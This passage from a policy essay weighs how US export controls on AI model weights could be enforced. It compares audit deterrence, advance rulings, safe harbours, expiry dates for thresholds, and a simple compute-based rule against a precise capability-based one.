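
With so many models, developers would have to classify most of them themselves, as exporters already do, while officials audited a sample. Whether this deters cheating depends on the penalty. BIS can generally impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a company's profit is a share $m$ of the sale price, and officials detect a violation with probability $q$. Cheating loses money on average if

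$$2q > m$$

To deter violations involving a machine with a 20 percent profit margin, officials would have to catch more than one in ten. A copy of a model costs almost nothing to make, so the margin might be 90 percent, and officials would have to catch almost half. Random audits are unlikely to catch that many. Criminal charges and the loss of export privileges add to the deterrent, but officials would still do better to concentrate on developers close to the threshold.

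Ordinary inspections would not help much. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them after shipment. An inspector can see whether a machine is still in the factory that ordered it, but finding a weights file on the right server does not rule out a copy elsewhere.

Advance rulings give developers more certainty. US Customs and Border Protection aims to answer most requests for a tariff ruling within 30 days, and importers can search its public database of more than 200,000 rulings, mostly from 1989 or later, for similar goods. BIS nominally has 14 days to classify an item. It generally keeps the answer confidential, so only the company that asked can learn from it. BIS could publish its reasoning about models with the trade secrets removed. It could also issue one ruling for a base model and all fine-tunes within stated limits on computation and subject, so that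 developers wouldn't have to ask again after every update.

A safe harbour would protect a developer that followed a set procedure from penalties if officials later disagreed with the result. The developer might have to run a published set of tests, save a fingerprint of the exported file and keep its training logs for five years. Small companies would benefit most, since they cannot hire a specialist for every fine-tune. Because the tests would be published, developers could train models to pass them, and the weights would be abroad by the time officials noticed. Protection should therefore exclude a developer that knew of a danger the tests had missed, and it should end as soon as officials object.

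Expiry dates would deal with thresholds that no longer fit the technology. The United States reviews its anti-dumping duties every five years and revokes them unless officials find that dumping and harm to domestic industry would probably continue or return. An entry for AI models might need a similar review every year or two. An annual review would have forced an earlier decision on the unenforced 2025 entry for model weights.

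But a control can also lapse because nobody has time to renew it, as seems to have happened with the software for reading satellite images. This is a risk at BIS. S&P Global reported a CSIS finding that, as of July 2026, BIS had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A safer design would raise the threshold by a fixed amount on the expiry date unless officials chose another figure, so that neglect would narrow the control but not end it.

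### A simple rule that errs, or a precise one nobody can check

Suppose developers want to export 1,000 closed models in a year, and 20 of them would seriously help someone build a weapon. A simple rule based on computation covers 60 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. A precise rule based on dangerous abilities would cover all 20 dangerous models and no others if every developer tested thoroughly and reported honestly. If the developers of half the dangerous models tested carelessly or hid the results, the precise rule would cover only 10. The simple rule would then cover more of the dangerous models, even though it describes them less accurately.

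One objection to the simple rule is that its mistakes are predictable. Developers would learn which dangerous models fell below the threshold and could make more of them, for example by distillation, so the figure of 15 would probably fall over time. Officials could adjust the threshold, but each adjustment would make the rule less simple and harder to plan around.

The simple rule also delays 45 harmless models by 62 days each, a total of more than seven and a half years, and some customers would buy elsewhere. The delays and lost sales are easier to accept if one leaked model could do irreversible harm, and harder if foreign developers already sell something similar.

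Supporters of a precise rule can also argue that it does not need perfect checking. Outside laboratories can test some models, employees can report false results, and a developer that hides a dangerous ability takes a serious legal risk. These methods would work best for a few large developers under close scrutiny and would do little about thousands of small companies making fine-tunes.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow made a related argument in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A detailed rule takes more work to write than a general standard but less to apply, because a standard requires someone to judge each case. Rules therefore make more sense when cases are frequent, and standards when they are rare and varied. By this reasoning, fine-tunes need a simple rule, while officials could judge the largest base models one at a time. Sixty models a year is few compared with 30,500 licence applications,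 but each model would need people who know how to test it. The 38 technical posts in BIS's budget request would support enforcement across every kind of controlled item, not just AI.
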